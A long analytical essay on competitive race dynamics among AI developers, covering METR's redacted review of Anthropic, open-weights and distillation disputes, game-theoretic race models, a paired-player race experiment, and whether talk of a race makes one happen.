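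Anthropic redacted nothing in a METR review published two weeks earlier, even though it had the right to veto it. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the company's case about misaligned models. A company mainly afraid of looking unsafe would have been more likely to censor that review than a review of the speed of its research. The comparison is imperfect because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal risk report, so they had fewer trade secrets to reveal.

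"Accelerate other AI developers" can refer to two harms. Anthropic would lose part of its lead, and if it is right that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, everybody would be in more danger. Both harms would come through rivals, so a reader who doesn't build AI should be able to see the evidence in confidence. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a committee of the British House of Commons the full report, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this was an argument against publishing the information but not against sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne also thought the refusal added to concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. That concern is fair, but a parliamentary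 committee is also more likely to leak than a contractor who signs a confidentiality agreement.

Because of the redactions, outsiders can check the public benchmark analysis but not much of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic concedes this. White wrote that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would not have known how much was missing. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

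The missing details can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public learned of these details only because METR read both versions. Competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out, since a rival could hardly have built a better model by learning that the estimate was just under two.

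Some critics want more than a trusted intermediary. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. The methods for measuring loss-of-control risk are so immature that auditors have few clear claims to verify, and other researchers need the evidence to improve the methods. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if the report couldn't be obtained without them, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. I find the case for accepting the redactions persuasive. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until METR's visit, details of the technology and its risks had come mainly from the companies. A rule that evaluators must publish everything would probably have kept METR out.

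### Why companies that are behind give models away

A company that releases a model gains outside improvements, reputation and recruits, but it also helps its rivals. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model this choice for companies or countries that care only about their distance from their best competitor. If everyone else stays closed, a laboratory should open its model when its own gain is larger than the rise in its best competitor's position.

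Suppose three laboratories score 100, 90 and 70 on a scale of scientific progress, and any of them would gain 6 points by opening its model. The rivals' gains depend on which laboratory opens its model.

| | Leader | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody opens** | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| **Only the third opens** | 102 | 101 | 76 |
| **Only the leader opens** | 106 | 105 | 90 |

The third laboratory opens its model because doing so reduces its gap to the leader from 30 points to 26. The second laboratory gains 11 points from this, more than the third does, but that doesn't deter the third, which is trying to catch the leader. If the leader opened its model instead, the three laboratories together would make 41 points of extra progress, but its lead would shrink from 10 points to 1, so it keeps its model closed.

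The result assumes that a weak laboratory has little to teach the leader, which is less true of companies only months behind. Mladenovic and colleagues also leave out revenue and misuse. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* reaches a related conclusion for two firms that can either use an existing technology or look for a faster one. When the reward for winning is high enough, the firms hide their intermediate discoveries, and innovation slows. On this account, belief in a winner-take-all prize would itself make laboratories more secretive.

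Companies also have more ordinary motives for releasing their models openly. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that keeping models closed protects a company from competitors only temporarily, and that giving work away attracts talent. Open weights also help Chinese companies reach foreign customers. A bank that would never send its data to a server in China can run the model on its own machines, which also means the Chinese company doesn't have to supply chips it lacks.

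France's Mistral makes a similar appeal to European businesses and governments that want control over their own AI. It released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its servers, even if another company reaches AGI first.

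If openness is a strategy for catching up, companies should become more secretive as they catch up with the leaders. The evidence for this is mixed. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had long promoted open models, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and cited safety. But Meta was behind at the time. Moonshot has kept releasing its models' weights while moving close to the leaders.

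### The dispute over distillation

Even if a laboratory hides its weights and methods, rivals can learn from the answers it sells by training their own models on them, which is called distillation. In 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. That reasoning is valuable training material, but it can also help outsiders notice when a model is doing something it shouldn't, so hiding it from rivals also reduced what outsiders could inspect.

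On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

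Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and American companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, so a company could still have broken a contract by using the technique. The more important disagreement is about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since the American view supports tighter controls and the other reflects better on Chinese engineers. Outsiders would need the companies' training records to decide between them, and companies keep those records secret.

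### Whether openness or secrecy makes a race worse

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that openness could intensify a race, because followers stay close behind the leader when laboratories publish their science and code. If making a system safe takes six months, for example, a leader with a year's advantage can do the work and still finish first, but one with a two-month advantage has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom still thought that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, and that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in the long term as well.

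Bostrom's argument for secrecy works only if secrecy produces long leads. The top American laboratories have published far less since 2023, yet they have overtaken one another within months, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Rivals can catch up because staff change employers, customers can train their own models on a laboratory's outputs, and researchers often find the same idea independently. These short leads suggest that laboratories have given up a good deal of outside scrutiny without gaining much time for safety. They don't refute Bostrom, because the gaps might have been even smaller if everyone had kept publishing.

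Secrecy also lets people overestimate a rival's progress. Altman could warn officials about a Chinese AGI project without naming a source partly because such a project would be secret if it existed. OpenAI's rush to solve the Navier–Stokes problem began with a rumour that overstated what two mathematicians had done, which the mathematicians could have corrected by publishing earlier. A laboratory that is behind also struggles to correct its rivals' overestimates, because they have little reason to believe it.

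These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom worried mostly about methods and the fear of hidden leads is about capabilities. A laboratory can reveal how good its models are without explaining how it made them. In November OpenAI published its trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) then published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". Each company gave up less than it would have if only it had published. On the same day, Anthropic refused to give the British committee the full METR report, so it seems to draw the line on what rivals may know roughly between results and methods. But Bostrom was less sure that openness about capabilities is safe, since a laboratory that learns exactly how close its rival is may decide that it has no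 time to spare.

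## How racing affects safety in models and in an experiment

In most formal models of AI races, a developer takes less care when a rival is close behind than when it has a comfortable lead. The models differ on whether rivals should know how advanced each other are, and on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. In the one experiment that put people in a simplified AI race, participants tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. But the results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, and the evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weak.

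### Why a narrow lead costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models Bostrom's worry about a laboratory that learns how close its rival is. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

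A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It compares two options:

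- **Overtaking** is worth just under s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
- **Letting the leader win** is worth (1 − e) × s, the chance that the leader's AI works times what a rival's success is worth.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

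With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. The leader's victory is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

The second team never wins in this outcome, but the leader would choose full safety if that team were not competing. The exact formula depends on the teams choosing only once and the higher score always winning. If a slightly weaker team could win by luck, the leader could not guarantee a win by keeping an exact margin.

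### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. Teams may know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

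| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest of the three. A team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak also can't tell whether the race is close, so it chooses at least a middling level of safety.

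A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and two very capable teams can be close. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the danger by three-quarters in the first case but by less than half in the second. Public information can also reduce the danger, as in the fourth row, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can take fewer risks.

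In 2013 it was reasonable to think that AI developers didn't know their own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. Companies that constantly test their models and publish some of the results are now closer to the other two cases, though they may still not know how far they are from AGI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They write about states, and their "performance" is capability minus safety, as before. A state with a performance lead of d wins with probability

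1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the formula for the leader's safety, Δ/e, returns.

If m is low, a state that cuts corners hardly improves its chance of winning, so it stays careful. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Two evenly matched states that know each other's capability have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny advantage decides the race, but that reason quickly disappears as luck becomes more important. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

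In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the order changes when m is 6. At that value, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. The harm from public information looks modest in that example. If luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. A small advantage in compute could decide who reaches AGI first if larger versions of today's models lead to it, but that advantage would matter much less if AGI needs a new idea.

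Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it then spent far more on building one. The physicist Edward Teller still feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations had made this seem improbable by the time the United States went ahead with the first test.

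Emery-Xu and colleagues also use Cold War cases to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the boast might have worked if the Soviets had backed it with evidence. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was real evidence, but it too made the Americans speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the two countries being close in satellite technology.

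Almost any reaction could fit the theory, because there are so few cases and the size of each gap was judged afterwards. These cases are also better evidence about speed than about safety, because a country can build missiles quickly without taking many risks with each one.

The analysis so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is doubtful for AI, since the laboratory in second place can also release a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter too, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest case, where enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows any capabilities, states that would otherwise choose less than full safety choose half as much when both sides' precautions count equally.

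Even the idea that a wide gap makes a race safer depends on the model. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they find that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, possibly because a state that is far behind and can't bear to lose will gamble.

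### Whether more competitors make a race riskier

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous if capabilities are completely unknown or completely public. With enmity of 1 and μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when capabilities are unknown and from 42% to 67% when they are public. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak and reckless than the best of two. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 6, the risk falls from about 2% to 0.5%.

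In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies instead of teams with fixed abilities. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

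They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A company expects to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than that.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a company values winning the race safely at $100 billion, and a disaster would cost it the equivalent of $900 billion, whoever caused it. Five companies have equal chances of winning, and there is a 15% chance that AGI ends in disaster.

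- **If the company wins,** it has an 85% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 15% chance of losing $900 billion. Its expected loss is $50 billion, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI.
- **If it quits while the others continue,** it still faces the 15% risk and gets no chance at the prize. Its expected loss is $135 billion.
- **If it stays in,** it faces the same risk but has a one-in-five chance of the prize. Its expected loss is $118 billion.

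The company therefore stays in the race. It would benefit from achieving AGI only if the risk of disaster were below 10%. If each new competitor raises the risk, the critical market size is the number of companies at which the risk passes 10%.

The $135 billion counts against the company whether it stays or quits, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its argument on this point. Normally, a company facing a costly and irreversible decision has good reason to wait, and the worse a mistake would be, the stronger that reason is. But a catastrophe that hits both rivals equally cancels out of the comparison between them, so only the fear of coming second influences the decision.

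The cancellation is exact only if one company's restraint doesn't change the risk. In the example, the company would do better to quit if quitting alone cut the chance of disaster by about two percentage points. A leading laboratory might reasonably think it had that much influence, though a small one probably wouldn't.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that companies above the cutoff "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. They might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down, including themselves. But executives who only want to look responsible could act the same way, so we can't use the model to tell who is sincere.

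Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk of disaster if the number of competitors is below the cutoff, because companies then spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk if the number is above the cutoff. A government that restricted compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few companies were racing. The researchers also find that a company can gain from credibly promising to go slowly, because its rivals slow down too, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

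These results depend on a large prize for finishing first and a direct trade-off between speed and safety. The finding about the number of competitors also depends on the industry's total resources staying the same when a company enters. In practice, a new company usually brings new investors. Some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, so a company does not always have to choose between speed and safety.

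A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless, perhaps because each has a smaller chance of the prize while still risking its own survival. All players choose the same level of activity, however much they value winning, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. On this account, merging two careful laboratories would do little good while a reckless one remained.

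Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead a company to release AI too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or to wait, so that it can learn from a rival's mistakes. Early release becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. This is a reason for concern about frontier laboratories, which mostly build the same kind of model.

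### When companies would slow down without being forced

In the models above, companies mostly decide once, but real laboratories can watch each other, slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when being able to do this would be enough for two profit-seeking companies to choose pacing, which means slowing AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

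At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed, and a rival developing at full speed reduces that growth by β.

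In the simplest version, the yearly rate of disaster is a constant, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then divide the possibilities into three regions:

- **Racing:** if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- **Coexistence:** between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Pacing:** if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

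In an equilibrium, neither company could do better by changing its own strategy. If the risk grows as AI advances, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" rate that summarises the risk a racing company would face over time.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 40% a year, β is 20% a year, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. The cutoffs are then 10% and 20%. The table shows the value of each path to a company that starts level with its rival, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

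| Rate of disaster | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 15% a year | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

Profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. The lower cutoff for the yearly risk of ruin is the difference between these two rates, so the companies would accept a risk of almost 10% a year for ten extra percentage points of growth.

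At 15%, both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that slowed down alone would mainly lose its lead to a rival that kept racing. Each would pace if it trusted the other to do the same, so this is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. At 25%, racing is no longer stable. A company that is ahead does better to wait at the safe level until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down.

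The companies may still race if AI is already far ahead of safety, because existing AI stays dangerous during a pause and the companies give up growth while they wait. With the numbers above, two evenly matched companies would pause for at most about a year if the rate of disaster were 15%, and about two years if it were 25%. If safety research needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing.

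Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5% and 10%, because the companies would give up less growth by staying safe.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model it has been using internally. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing, and it can keep that lead afterwards. In the middle region, the companies therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

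The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on how near the companies are to the lower cutoff. In the example, pacing can withstand a delay of up to about three years if the rate of disaster is 15%, but only about six months if it is 11%. A gap of a few months between internal and public models could therefore prevent pacing or make no difference. The length of the delay doesn't matter in the racing region, where nobody paces permanently, or in the pacing region, where no delay can prevent permanent pacing.

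Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress. This seems to conflict with the warning from Armstrong and colleagues that public information is dangerous, but the two models differ in what a competitor can do with the information. In Armstrong's older model, a team learns how close its rival is and then makes a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company can keep checking whether its rival is sticking to a slower pace, and respond if it isn't. Publishing capabilities therefore looks more useful when companies are holding back to some degree than when each has already decided to race.

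The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic may matter less to a rival trying to detect cheating than they do for public scrutiny. The rival needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, which METR published, but not how it achieves that speed.

Several of the model's assumptions favour pacing. The model assumes that safety research continues at the same speed however slowly the companies develop AI, although some laboratories argue that they need frontier models to do this research. It also assumes that there are only two companies and that both know exactly how dangerous AI is. In reality, one company might think the yearly risk was 5% and the other 25%, and the first would see no reason to stop. Another assumption makes pacing harder. The companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they would find it easier to pace if they also cared about everyone else's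 losses.

### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

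The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

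Under these rules, a game lasts nine rounds on average. In a game of that length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. So players would be worse off if both always chose unsafe rather than safe in the 60% and 90% groups, but not in the 10% group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. Participants played unsafely about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't significantly predict how safely they played in the race.

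The rules may partly explain why the higher risk made no difference. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize, which makes this an extremely decisive race in the terms Emery-Xu and colleagues use. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one such move in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

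The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. Its participants played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary figures are clear. The comparison is imperfect because the later group played at a different time and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics in their main regressions, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

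Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round. In the simpler versions, an opponent's unsafe move more than doubled the odds, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 70%. The link remained significant in both full versions, which let the effects of each player's last move and their positions depend on one another.

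The copying was weaker in the preregistered analysis, where the effect of the opponent's last move just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That analysis gives every pair its own typical level of unsafe play. If two players provoke each other throughout a game, that level may include some of their influence on each other. I think the copying is probably real, because people behave in much the same way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but its size is uncertain.

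The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind tended to play unsafe more often. This association was significant in the full regression that accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the other full regression (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed, and in the simpler regressions players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

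They also modeled a population that uses four simple strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. The model reproduces the rough pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when the players make many random choices. Since the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had behaved, the fit is not an independent test of the model.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. People might take more care if they could ruin somebody else, or less if they expected the other player to ruin them anyway. The largest bonus for the whole session was £5, so the results are weak evidence of how an executive would treat a small chance of catastrophe.

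Every participant faced a rival and read the same instructions about a race for "technological supremacy", so the researchers can't say how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from being told it was a race. The formal models leave this open too, because their players already know that they are racing and how much they would gain by winning. None of these studies varied what people heard about the race while keeping the prize and the risks the same.

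## Whether belief in a race creates one, and whether it can be reversed

Belief in a race has helped create one between companies. The clearest example is OpenAI, which exists partly because Altman and Musk feared that Google would build AGI first. There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has pushed China into racing. In 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower progress, but their firmest commitments so far let outsiders monitor their pace but don't limit it.

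### How the claim could make itself true

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they worried that the language of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the situation.

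Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race toward a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, Transformer reports. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for "a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires". They explain it through the security dilemma, a concept from international relations in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure.

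Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Companies, officials or commentators say that a rival is racing.
2. People with power believe them.
3. They speed up, drop rules or try to slow the rival down.
4. The rival sees a threat, and its own advocates of caution lose influence.
5. The rival starts to race, so the original claim comes true.

There is good evidence for the first three steps in the United States, where companies warned about China for years, senior officials came to share the worry, and the government restricted chip exports and loosened safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) suggests that the idea also persists because people like clear enemies and decisive action.

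The evidence for the fourth step is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the kind of effect the theory predicts.

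Politicians find it hard to propose cooperation on AI without appearing to give up an advantage, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Transformer reports that when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list more concrete obstacles in The Wire China. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Both decisions made cooperation harder, but ordinary security concerns could explain them without any belief in a race to AGI.

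The fifth step is the weakest. Americans have warned of an AI race with China since 2017, and the Chinese government was still not clearly racing to AGI nine years later. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues both that China isn't racing and that saying it is could make it race, but evidence for the first claim weakens the second, because it suggests that years of warnings haven't had that effect. The effect may be delayed, since China's leaders would have to believe in AGI before they could fear losing a race to it. But if they started racing in 2027, the obvious explanation would be that AI had become much more capable, and it would be hard to show that American rhetoric was the cause.

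The argument that belief in a race creates one works better for companies, because fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, which later overtook it. The fear had a basis, since Google's DeepMind was already trying to build AGI. Still, it helped turn a field with one dominant company into a contest, and Anthropic and OpenAI now have policies that let them relax safeguards if a rival is careless.

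A leader can also speed up its rivals without frightening them, because, as Arbel and Tokson point out, knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI said little about how its o1 model worked when it released it in September 2024, but the release showed that giving a model more time to reason improves its results. That gave DeepSeek a reason to pursue the method whatever it believed about American intentions, and four months later it had its own reasoning model.

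The large potential rewards may also be enough to start a race. In role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races broke out between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies were especially likely when governments let them act freely and ignored the risks. If the rewards can start a race, ending talk of one would remove only one of its causes.

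### What experiments and surveys can tell us

No one seems to have run an experiment comparing how people act when they are told a race is under way with how they act when they are not. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could use Fernández Domingos and Han's game and keep the payoffs the same, but describe it to half the players as a race and to the other half as a series of investment decisions.

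The closest large study is an American survey from 2019, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Respondents read one of three short news articles, or none. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

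The article arguing for investment had no clear effect. The one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and nothing else changed opinion much. The Musk result may be due to chance, since the other warning was very similar but didn't work, and three articles and two questions gave six chances to find an effect. More importantly, every respondent had first read that "Leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", so the study tested only arguments about what to do in a race.

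On average, respondents weakly favoured both investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and working with it.

A much smaller test, the pilot in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, gave a result one would not expect from the self-fulfilling argument. About half of its 42 participants, all members of a LessWrong chat group, first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because a Chinese AI has started improving itself and will soon control China's weapons. That group then gave higher estimates of the chance that the two countries would cooperate in the next hundred years. Their average estimate for a mutual pause in AI development was 19%, against 13% in the other group. But 38% of them, or about eight people, authorised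 the strike. The sample is far too small to support much, and people in a rationalist chat group are unlikely to react as generals would.

Opinion polls show that people can accept the race claim without wanting to sacrifice safety for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents to a June 2026 survey called American leadership extremely or very important, and that three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Yet Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that China might take the lead.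 However, the argument is mainly about the people who decide how fast laboratories work, rather than voters.

### When holding back makes sense

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so both race.

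Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are too favorable to racing. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, though both sides would still race because each prefers 1 to 0. They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might never gain the power to dominate, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

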